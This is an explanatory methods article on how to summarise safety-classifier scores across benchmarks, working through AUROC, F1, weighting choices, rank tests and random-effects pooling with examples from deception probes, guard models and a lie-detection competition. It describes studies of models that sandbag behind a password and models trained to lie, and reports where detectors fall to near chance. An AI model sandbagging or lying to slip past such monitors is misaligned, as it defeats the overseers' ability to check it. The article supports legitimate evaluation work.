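# How to report a safety classifier's performance when results vary across benchmarks: random-effects pooling, I², prediction intervals and moderator analysis

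## What safety classifiers are scored on, and why the scores differ

A safety classifier is a program that labels what a language model receives, writes or computes as acceptable or unacceptable. Developers use these classifiers to block requests for dangerous help, catch jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) and look for signs that a model is lying or hiding its abilities. Here, "detector" means any such classifier, and "subject model" means the model it examines. Researchers test a detector on a benchmark, a set of examples with known correct labels, and publish a score.

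The same detector often scores very differently on different benchmarks. A deception detector may separate lies from honest replies almost perfectly on one dataset and do worse than chance on another. Anyone deciding whether to rely on it has to know which score to use. Medicine has long had a similar problem, because trials of the same treatment rarely agree, and its statisticians developed a set of methods called meta-analysis to deal with it.

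### Three kinds of detector

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. A probe is a small classifier, often plain logistic regression, that takes activations as input. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) build their probes from short factual statements. They feed each statement to the model under study as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Because the reply is identical both times, the probe can tell the two apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations. They also leave out the last five tokens (word fragments) of each reply so that the probe cannot just learn whether the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which covers three large open models, uses a far larger training set of 152,980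 examples, and performance had still not clearly levelled off at that size.

Guard models are language models trained for moderation, and they work on text alone. In the common design, described in *TRACE* (2026), the guard model checks a user's prompt or a model's reply against a list of risk categories and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guard models with 110 million to 20 billion parameters. A judge model is similar, but it is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess another model's output or its chain of thought, the reasoning that model writes before answering.

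Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) looked for it by reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes, applying deception probes, and briefly training the suspect model on correct answers to see whether its score jumped. Each verdict covers a whole model, whereas a probe or guard model usually judges a single reply, so even a large experiment yields few cases. The cases are also artificial, because they were model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour so they can test detectors on it. These models performed badly unless a password appeared in the prompt, which let the experimenters confirm that the hidden ability was there.

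### Measures of performance

Suppose a probe scores ten replies, four deceptive and six honest, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Truth | Score | Flagged at 0.50? | Flagged at 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | deceptive | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| C | honest | 0.70 | yes | no |
| D | deceptive | 0.60 | yes | no |
| E | honest | 0.55 | yes | no |
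| F | deceptive | 0.35 | no | no |
| G | honest | 0.30 | no | no |
| H | honest | 0.20 | no | no |
| I | honest | 0.15 | no | no |
| J | honest | 0.05 | no | no |

AUROC is the probability that a random positive case (here, a deceptive reply) scores above a random negative one. Four deceptive and six honest replies make 24 pairs. The probe ranks 21 of them correctly and misranks D against C, and F against both C and E, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair. A value of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains why this area equals the share of pairs ranked correctly.

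The other measures need a threshold. With the line at 0.50, the probe flags five replies:

- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positives that the detector flags: 3/4, or 0.75.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 2/6, or 0.33.
- Balanced accuracy averages the true positive rate with the share of negatives correctly left alone: (0.75 + 0.67)/2, or 0.71. Chance is 0.5.
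- F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

Moving the threshold to 0.75 leaves only A and B flagged. The detector now misses half the lies and raises no false alarms, so the true positive rate falls to 0.50, the false positive rate falls to zero, and balanced accuracy rises to 0.75. F1 stays at 0.67 despite these changes. AUROC cannot change because it does not depend on the threshold.

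F1 also depends on the mix of cases, which makes it harder to compare across benchmarks. If the benchmark held sixty honest replies with the same pattern of scores, F1 at the 0.50 threshold would drop from 0.67 to 0.22. Precision would fall too, but every other measure would stay the same.

A classifier with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%.

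Research groups differ in which of these measures they publish, and some benchmarks limit which ones can be computed. Three of the four datasets that Harsh and colleagues pooled contain no safe examples, so a detector's recall can be computed on those three, but its false positive rate and AUROC cannot.

### Sampling error

Scores differ between benchmarks partly because of sampling error. A benchmark has a finite number of examples, and a different sample of similar examples would give a slightly different score. The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score obtained and the score that unlimited examples would give.

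For an AUROC of A, with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, Hanley and McNeil give

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

where Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. When only the AUROC is known, the usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Clinical researchers plan studies this way. For *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, an expected AUROC of 0.75 with about 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other gave a standard error of 0.047.

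For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives a standard error of 0.032 at 50 examples per class, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. At 500 per class, the standard error falls by a factor of a little over three, to 0.010, and the interval narrows to 0.88–0.92. Some benchmarks in current use have fewer than 50 examples per class. AI Liar, one of the deception datasets that Natarajan and colleagues use, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, which gives a standard error of 0.044 at the same AUROC.

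Errors of this size matter when two detectors perform similarly. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two AUROCs. Distinguishing 0.82 from 0.80 takes between 909 and 3,709 cases per class, depending on the type of data and how strongly the two tests' results are correlated, while distinguishing 0.90 from 0.80 takes between 36 and 142.

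The formula also assumes that every example is independent, which tends to make benchmark results look more precise than they are. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a medical meta-analysis that uses the same formula to fill in missing standard errors, warns that it may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Safety benchmarks have a similar problem when many samples share a prompt. The test set that Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built for prompted lying in *Did you lie?* has about 5,000 samples, but these draw on only 64 lie-inducing and 64 honesty-inducing prompts. If a detector fails on one prompt, it will probably misclassify dozens of samples, and the true sampling error is then larger than the formula gives for 5,000 independent samples.

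### Real differences between benchmarks

Sampling error is far too small to explain the published gaps. One probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten benchmarks of Natarajan and colleagues. Based on the number of examples in the lowest- and highest-scoring benchmarks, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.005, while the scores differ by 0.61. More examples would make both scores more precise but would not close the gap.

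A guard model's score can also vary widely between benchmarks. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard caught all 103 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark but only 54.55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT, another benchmark. The standard error of the second figure is about four percentage points. The next four guard models in the ranking caught all 154 StrongREJECT prompts. The gap is therefore specific to Qwen Guard on StrongREJECT, and a single difficulty rating for each benchmark would not remove it.

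Some of the real differences in scores come from the behaviour being tested. Cooney and colleagues ran four lie detectors on subject models prompted to lie, and then on model organisms trained to lie. For the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought, median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones. All four detectors also tended to do better on more capable subject models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models.

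Other differences come from how people label the data and have little to do with the detector. One of the datasets in the guard-model comparison grades toxicity from 0 to 1, so someone has to choose the score at which content counts as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues raised that threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall on the pooled data rose from 0.712 to 0.923 and its precision fell from 0.965 to 0.338, even though its answers had not changed. Evaluators also have to choose how to count Qwen Guard's third label, "controversial". If it counts as unsafe, the model's recall is 83.97%, which ranks first among the 14. If it counts as safe, recall is 46.75%, which ranks tenth.

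Labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models believe the opposite of what they say. Under their definition, a model that sincerely believes a falsehood, or repeats it by reflex, is not lying, so a lie detector that doesn't flag it has made no mistake. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect wrong labels rather than a poor detector. A "real difference" in scores means only one that would remain with unlimited examples, whatever its cause, so wrong labels can produce one.

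### Benchmarks in the place of clinical studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from several studies of the same question, using a measure of each estimate's precision. Suppose a dozen hospitals have tried the same blood test for a disease. Each reports how well the test separated sick patients from healthy ones, but each result is a little off because the hospital saw a limited number of patients. The simplest kind of meta-analysis assumes that the test's true accuracy is the same everywhere and that the results differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true accuracy to vary between hospitals, perhaps because some have sicker patients, and estimates both the average accuracy and how widely the true accuracies spread around it.

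The safety classifier corresponds to the blood test, each benchmark to a hospital's study, and the labelled examples to the patients.

Researchers already use the method on language technology. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) pools 20 studies of programs that classify the sentiment of a text. Average accuracy was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85, and nearly all the variation reflected real differences between and within studies. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) treats each of 126 configurations of software-writing agents as one study. The closest precedent is *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which treats its test sets as a sample from a larger population of datasets and estimates what to expect on a new one. Nobody appears to have published a random-effects meta-analysis of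 deception probes, guard models or sandbagging detectors.

The parallel is imperfect because no one draws benchmarks at random from a list of all the ways a model might lie or a user might ask for something harmful. How much this matters depends on what the reported number is used for.

What, then, should a developer report as the performance of a detector whose scores vary this much from one benchmark to another?

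- A plain mean adds up the benchmark scores and divides by their number.
- A random-effects estimate with a prediction interval gives the average true score, together with a range meant to contain the detector's true score on one new benchmark of the same sort.
- Separate results by type of case give one figure for each kind of behaviour or input, such as prompted lies and trained lies, and no overall figure.
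- The worst case gives the lowest score on any benchmark and treats that as the performance a user can count on.

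## The case for a plain mean across benchmarks

Most comparisons of guard models lead with an average. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with the mean F1 over three open datasets: WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). Each dataset counts for a third, so ToxicChat, the largest, does not dominate. Developers present their own models in the same way. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 for its small guard over five prompt benchmarks, against 89.4 for the best competitor. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports averages of 90.9 and 92.1 for its two models over seven benchmarks, against 87.0 for the strongest rival.

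Other groups weight the average by benchmark size. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, multiply each benchmark's F1 by its number of examples before averaging, because their benchmarks range from about 100 to 3,000 examples. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adopts their method by name, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) applies it to 32 benchmarks with up to 14,000 examples each.

A third method is to merge examples from different datasets before computing scores. The leaderboard for GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets, puts more than 30,000 English prompts from many sources into one set and computes a single F1. It does the same for English conversations and for prompts in each of German, French, Italian and Spanish, then takes the plain mean of the six F1 scores. The guard model MD-Judge ranks second of 15 models on English conversations and sixth on English prompts, but eleventh overall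 because it does badly in the other four languages. That overall rank would mislead a company with only English-speaking users.

Some leaderboards rank classifiers by other kinds of mean. HiveTrace's *Methodology* places each guard on a chart by the arithmetic means of its false positive and false negative rates, but ranks the guards by a harmonic mean within each family of datasets and a geometric mean across families. The harmonic and geometric means both pull the result towards the lowest scores. For two benchmarks with scores of 0.90 and 0.50, the arithmetic mean is 0.70, the geometric mean 0.67 and the harmonic mean 0.64.

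### How the weights change the headline

Suppose a guard model is tested on two benchmarks. The numbers are invented.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Harmful | Flagged | Correctly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| B | 900 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| A and B merged | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 95 | 0.63 |

Equal weighting gives 0.70. Weighting by number of prompts gives (100 × 0.90 + 900 × 0.50)/1,000, or 0.54. Merging gives 0.63.

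The last two differ because F1 ignores safe prompts that the guard correctly leaves unflagged. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged prompts plus the number of harmful prompts. Merging therefore weights each benchmark's F1 by that sum, which is 100 for A and 200 for B, while weighting by size also counts the 750 safe prompts in B that the guard didn't flag. The weights depend partly on the guard's own behaviour, so a second guard that flagged more of B would have a merged score in which B counted for more.

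The choice of weighting can decide which guard scores highest. Liu and colleagues publish each benchmark's F1 and size, so readers can calculate the mean that equal weighting would have given.

| Benchmark | Prompts | LLaMA Guard | LLaMA Guard 2 | WildGuard | GuardReasoner 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 61.60 | 47.10 | 70.80 | 78.20 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,756 | 56.00 | 70.90 | 88.90 | 89.01 |
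| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 75.80 | 76.10 | 72.10 | 71.87 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 359 | 74.10 | 71.80 | 89.40 | 91.39 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 67.20 | 94.00 | 98.90 | 89.10 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 93.00 | 95.80 | 99.50 | 100.00 |
| Mean weighted by size (published) | | 64.89 | 63.62 | 77.99 | 80.76 |
| Mean with equal weights (own calculation) | | 71.28 | 75.95 | 86.60 | 86.60 |

When benchmarks are weighted by size, the original LLaMA Guard narrowly beats its successor, but with equal weights the successor leads by almost five points. Equal weighting also eliminates GuardReasoner 3B's 2.8-point lead over WildGuard, most of which came from ToxicChat, which supplies 41% of the prompts. Merging benchmarks into one dataset can also give the largest source too much influence on the ranking. In Harsh and colleagues' merged data, 67,521 of 79,331 examples come from one source. Qwen Guard has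 the best recall on that set but would be last of the top five if the four sources counted equally.

None of these weightings is clearly wrong. Equal weights treat every benchmark as equally important, including one with 100 prompts. Weighting by size makes a benchmark's importance depend on how many examples its makers collected. Merging the benchmarks makes most sense if the combined set resembles the traffic a guard will receive, which nobody has shown for these collections.

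Papers also add to the confusion by using "macro-F1" for different averages. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses "macro-F1 across benchmarks" for an average over benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses "macro-F1" for the average of two F1 scores on a single test, one with harmful content as the positive class and the other with safe content. On one of the paper's test sets, this average is 0.866, while the ordinary F1 for harmful content is 0.852.

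### What a fixed suite offers

The plain mean is best defended as a summary of the detector's answers to the examples in a fixed set of benchmarks, named in advance. Used this way, it doesn't require assuming that the benchmarks represent anything else, or estimating how much scores vary in some wider population. Sampling error matters only when generalising to other examples. The remaining uncertainty is whether the detector would give the same answers again. Artificial Analysis limits this by running the models at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from their output.

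A plain mean is also easy to audit. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the size-weighted averages for both LLaMA Guards from the table above, to the second decimal. But an audit requires everyone to use a benchmark's name for the same test. Liu and colleagues tested on 2,853 ToxicChat prompts and Artificial Analysis on 5,083, so their ToxicChat scores come from different tests. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation for a collection of guard models maintained by Mozilla.ai, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same comparison group, down to the dataset revision.

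The suite has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because the choice of benchmarks can change the ranking as much as how they are weighted. Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards on 19 groups of benchmarks, three of which they had built themselves and used during development. Their own guard came third, with a score of 0.7432. They also published its score on the 16 public groups alone, 0.7153, which put it fifth.

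Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that an average across datasets means nothing if the scores are not comparable, and that one extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. He makes an exception for sets of related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals. He found averaging in at most 10% of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference in any year from 1999 to 2003.

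Guard benchmarks all concern harmful content, but their F1 scores are hard to compare because F1 depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. A useless guard that flags every prompt would score 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are unsafe, 0.62 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 are unsafe, and only 0.13 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore a much better result on ToxicChat than on XSTest, but a plain mean treats the two as equal. Averaging AUROC or balanced accuracy would avoid this particular problem.

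### Comparing two detectors on the same benchmarks

A fixed suite is most useful for choosing between detectors. WildGuard's scores in the table range from 70.80 to 99.50, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. GuardReasoner 3B was tested on the same six benchmarks and scored within two points of WildGuard on four of them. Taking the difference between the two guards' scores on each benchmark removes the effect of the difficulty they share.

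Pairing also works on single examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two language models by their difference on each question, instead of by two overall scores with separate error bars. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the differences vary less than the scores do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that a leaderboard cannot, in general, give each model one error bar valid for every comparison, because the uncertainty depends on which two models are compared.

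Question-level pairing can establish that one detector beats another on a given benchmark. To ask whether it is better across benchmarks, Demšar treats each dataset as a single observation. The sample size is then the number of datasets, however many examples they contain. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which has four steps:

1. Subtract one detector's score from the other's on each dataset.
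2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with the smallest ranked 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that the first detector won, and separately those that the second won.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a published critical value. If it is at or below that value, chance alone would rarely produce so lopsided a result.

Demšar's example uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the smaller is below the 5% critical value of 21, so the difference is significant. Because the test uses ranks, one very large difference cannot dominate the result, as it can with a mean.

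The test gives a very different result for GuardReasoner 3B and WildGuard. GuardReasoner wins on four benchmarks, whose ranks add up to 13. WildGuard wins on two, including the largest difference, 9.80 points on HarmBench, and its ranks add up to 8. With six datasets, the smaller sum would have to be zero for the difference to be significant. GuardReasoner's published average is 2.8 points higher, but these six benchmarks provide no good evidence that it is the better guard in general.

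They could not have provided much anyway, because with five or six datasets, one detector has to win on every one to reach significance at the 5% level, even by the simpler sign test, which only counts wins. Significance is even harder to reach when a study compares more than two detectors. For these studies, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the detectors on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A follow-up, the Nemenyi test, gives the gap in average rank that any two detectors need for a significant difference. For seven guards on five benchmarks, the size of the prompt comparison in *GLiGuard*, his formula gives a gap of about four places, when the largest possible is six. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) extends his methods for studies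 that compare every detector with every other. In tests based on average ranks, adding a third detector can also change the result for the first two. The Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because it uses only the two detectors' scores.

These tests also assume that the datasets are independent, and some are not. The English and Russian prompt-injection sets that Oblakov and colleagues use are translations of the same 4,417 attacks, so wins on both are closer to one independent result than to two.

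Testing for significance across benchmarks removes part of the plain mean's appeal. We can say that detector A beat detector B by two points on this suite without making any assumptions, but calling the difference significant treats the benchmarks as a sample from some larger set, which is the assumption the plain mean was supposed to avoid.

### From the suite to the next benchmark

The mean measures how a detector did on this suite. People choosing a detector usually want to know how it will do on something new, and they often read the mean as a prediction of that. When IBM's Granite Guardian models led the GuardBench ranking, IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* cited scores of 86% and 85% as further confirmation of the models' capabilities, and one of the researchers was pleased by "how well they generalized". The inference that they generalize has some basis,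 since the team had not tested the models on some of those benchmarks before. But an average of 86% doesn't show how far below 86% the next result might fall.

WildGuard's scores in the table from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check of how well a plain mean predicts the score on a new benchmark. Each of the six scores can be predicted from the mean of the other five. The prediction for ToxicChat is 89.8, but the actual score is 70.8. For OpenAI Moderation, the prediction is 89.5 and the actual score is 72.1. Across all six benchmarks, the predictions are off by 12 points on average, and four are off by more than 14. This is a small check on one guard, and the varying share of harmful prompts probably accounts for some of the error. Still, a buyer who expected about 87 on the next benchmark would have been far off most of the time.

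The mean can also be too optimistic when a classifier has been trained on data from the same benchmarks. GuardReasoner's training data include the training portions of ToxicChat, WildGuard's dataset and Aegis. GuardReasoner 3B beats WildGuard on all three of the matching tests, and loses on two of the other three. Six results are too few to establish that the training data explain this difference, but a developer normally won't have trained on data from a new benchmark.

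Defenders of the plain mean can reply that readers are at fault. They would publish the full table beside the mean and claim nothing beyond the suite. Some evaluators come close to this. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues average five safety benchmarks for language models (not detectors), and write that they cannot call any model safe because their tests do not cover every risk. Artificial Analysis plots recall separately from the share of safe content allowed, and tells readers that no single guardrail is best. HiveTrace warns that it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so small gaps in its ranking may mean nothing.

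The reply shows that reporting the mean is honest. A full table also lets readers apply their own weights, drop benchmarks that don't resemble their use, and find failures that the mean hides. The reply is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to deploy a detector, because that decision always concerns inputs outside the suite. If the evaluator doesn't say what the scores imply for those inputs, the developer has to guess from the table, and will probably start from the mean.

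## The case for a random-effects estimate

Random-effects meta-analysis lets developers estimate a classifier's average performance beyond the benchmarks they tested, provided that those benchmarks can be treated as a sample from a larger population. Medical researchers often summarise the performance of AI models this way. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) pooled AUROCs from 451 studies and found an average of 0.86. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (Park, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on nine groups of patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.658 to 0.880, and the pooled value was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.85.

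Park and colleagues decided against merging all 1,412 patients to compute a single AUROC because treatment succeeded more often in some groups than in others, so a model could raise its AUROC just by telling the groups apart. Merging safety benchmarks carries the same risk. Suppose 90 of the 100 replies in one benchmark are deceptive, and 10 of the 100 in another. A detector ranks replies at random within each benchmark but scores every reply in the first higher than any reply in the second. Its AUROC is 0.50 on each benchmark and 0.90 on the merged set.

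### The model

The random-effects model splits each score into three parts:

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the detector's score on benchmark i, and μ is its average true score across the population of benchmarks. uᵢ is the difference between the true score on benchmark i and that average, and its variance is the between-benchmark variance, τ². eᵢ is sampling error, and its variance, vᵢ, is the square of the standard error. The model usually assumes that uᵢ and eᵢ are normally distributed.

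The simpler common-effect model assumes that the true score is the same on every benchmark, so it leaves out uᵢ and becomes yᵢ = μ + eᵢ. Both models take a weighted average of the scores, but the common-effect weight is 1/vᵢ and the random-effects weight is 1/(vᵢ + τ²) (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015, *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*).

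The extra term, τ², can change the weights a great deal. If a large benchmark has a sampling variance of 0.01 and a small one has 0.10, the common-effect model gives the large one ten times the weight. If τ² is 1, the random-effects weights are 0.99 and 0.91, which are nearly equal. A very large benchmark gives a precise estimate of the detector's score on that benchmark, but it is still only one example of how benchmarks differ.

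The common-effect assumption is hard to believe for detectors, because the gaps between benchmarks are many times larger than sampling error. Clinical researchers reject it with less evidence. The protocol in *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* specifies random effects before any results are available, because a model's performance may reasonably differ between populations with different mixes of patients.

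The names of these models are easy to confuse. Many authors call the common-effect model the "fixed-effect" model. Veroniki and colleagues distinguish it from the "fixed-effects" model, with an s, in which each study's true value is a constant unrelated to the others. Of these models, the fixed-effects model is the most similar to a plain mean over a fixed suite.

### Six results from a lie-detection competition

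Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) announces a competition to build lie detectors for large open models. A reply counts as a lie if the subject model states something it believes to be false, and the rules rank detectors by average AUROC across held-out datasets. EleutherAI, an AI research group that entered the contest in July 2026, published the scores of the organisers' baseline detectors on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, with subject models from three families. The strongest baseline, a judge model that reads the conversation but does not use the subject model's activations, had a mean AUROC of 0.758 over the six combinations of dataset and model family.

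EleutherAI reports 400 rows per dataset but not how many are lies. The standard errors below assume 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies in each of the six combinations. The balanced accuracies in the same post are consistent with this assumption, because each is a multiple of 0.0025 after rounding, as it must be with 200 replies in each class.

| Dataset | Subject model | AUROC (published) | Standard error | Logit of AUROC | Standard error of logit |
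|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.970 | 0.009 | 3.48 | 0.30 |
| Iris | Qwen 3.5 | 0.964 | 0.010 | 3.29 | 0.28 |
| Iris | Gemma 3 | 0.949 | 0.011 | 2.92 | 0.24 |
| Notus | Nemotron 3 Super | 0.611 | 0.028 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Notus | Qwen 3.5 | 0.526 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Notus | Gemma 3 | 0.530 | 0.029 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last three columns are own calculations, as are all the pooled figures for the competition that follow.

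A recent medical review provides a protocol for the rest. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) collected 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. The models' published AUROCs ranged from near chance to near perfect, much like those of safety detectors. Reporting was incomplete, so Shahzad and colleagues calculated the standard error from the 95% confidence interval where a study gave one, and used the Hanley–McNeil formula where it did not. If a study gave only its total size, they assumed that 40% of cases ended in a birth. They flagged every such approximation and left a study out of the pooled figure if they could not estimate its variance.

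### From AUROC to logit

Shahzad and colleagues begin by converting each AUROC, A, to its logit:

y = ln[A / (1 − A)]

An AUROC of 0.5 has a logit of zero. Values near 1 spread out towards infinity, so the ceiling disappears.

In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) tested whether this helps. They simulated 1,000 studies of one prediction model with 500,000 patients in each, so that sampling error was negligible and they could see the distribution of true AUROCs. When the strength of the model's predictor varied between studies, the AUROCs were often skewed. The skew was worst when they averaged about 0.9, because an AUROC of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall much further. The logit transformation removed much of the skew, more than the logarithm or the arcsine did. Some skew remained when the predictor was strong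 or its strength varied widely.

The standard error also has to move to the new scale. The delta method does this by asking how much the logit changes when the AUROC changes slightly. The answer is 1/[A(1 − A)] times as much, so

SE(y) = SE(A) / [A(1 − A)]

For the judge's 0.970 on Iris, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.0087. Dividing by 0.970 × 0.030 gives 0.30.

Perfect scores are a problem because the logit of 1 is infinite. They usually come from small test sets. Before running their analysis, Park and colleagues set a minimum group size of 30 positive–negative pairs, which they applied equally to their own model and its competitors. An evaluator of detectors would also need to fix such a rule in advance, because dropping a detector's perfect scores afterwards would lower its average and keeping them would require an arbitrary correction.

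### How much the true scores vary

The next step is to check whether sampling error alone could explain the differences. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances between the scores and the common-effect mean, μ̂, with each distance weighted by precision:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)², where wᵢ = 1/vᵢ

The six results give a Q of 319. If the judge's true AUROC were the same for all of them, Q would average 5, one less than the number of results, and would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time.

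The DerSimonian–Laird method, the default in much statistical software, turns the excess into an estimate of the between-benchmark variance. With k results,

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwᵢ − (Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)]

or zero if the result is negative. The denominator converts the excess from units of Q to units of variance. For the judge, τ² = (318.7 − 5)/199.2, or 1.57. The sampling variances run from 0.01 to 0.09, so almost all of the spread is real. The neurosurgery models that Ghimire and colleagues pooled had a τ² of only 0.27 on the same scale, even though they predicted many different outcomes in different kinds of patient.

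Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, is the method that Shahzad and colleagues prefer. It solves

τ² = Σwᵢ²[(yᵢ − μ̂)² − vᵢ] / Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

The first term is a weighted average of the squared distances from the mean, minus the part due to sampling error. The second corrects for having estimated the mean from the same data. Because τ² appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts from a guess, calculates the weights and the mean, updates τ² and repeats until the value settles. *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* notes that the value occasionally fails to settle.

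For the judge, REML gives 2.71, which is 72% higher than the DerSimonian–Laird figure. DerSimonian–Laird starts from the common-effect weights, which give 84% of the total weight to the three Notus results, and these barely differ from one another. The gap is consistent with the findings of Veroniki and colleagues, who compared 16 estimators and report that DerSimonian–Laird can underestimate τ², especially when the true value is large. They recommend REML for continuous outcomes, along with the Paule–Mandel method. They also warn that any estimate of τ² is very imprecise when there are few studies, which applies here because there are only six.

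The choice of estimator can decide whether a finding counts as significant. Shahzad and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.814 for models tested only on data like their training data, and 0.756 for those tested on data from a later period or another clinic. The difference was significant with DerSimonian–Laird (p = 0.02) but not with REML (p = 0.11). An evaluator who tried both and published the more convenient result would mislead readers, so evaluators should choose the estimator before the analysis and name it in the report.

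### The pooled mean and its interval

Once τ² is estimated, each result gets a new weight of 1/(vᵢ + τ²), and the pooled mean is Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. The judge's six results now have almost equal weights, each between 16.2% and 17.0% of the total. The mean logit is 1.70, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.85. Using REML's larger τ² also gives an AUROC of 0.85.

The standard 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96/√Σwᵢ. For the judge, it runs from 0.66 to 0.94 after conversion. This calculation treats τ² as known exactly, which makes the interval too narrow when there are few results.

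The Hartung–Knapp method makes two changes. It multiplies the standard error by a factor based on how far the scores actually lie from the mean:

H = √[Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1)]

It also replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.57 for six results. The judge's H is 1.30, and the interval widens to 0.49–0.97, which includes 0.5. The judge did far better than chance on every Iris result, but we cannot conclude from these six scores that it would beat chance on average across the population of benchmarks.

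The Hartung–Knapp interval also depends less on the estimate of τ². With REML, the standard interval for the judge is 0.59–0.95, noticeably wider than with DerSimonian–Laird. The Hartung–Knapp interval stays at 0.49–0.97 because H falls to 1.00, which offsets the larger τ².

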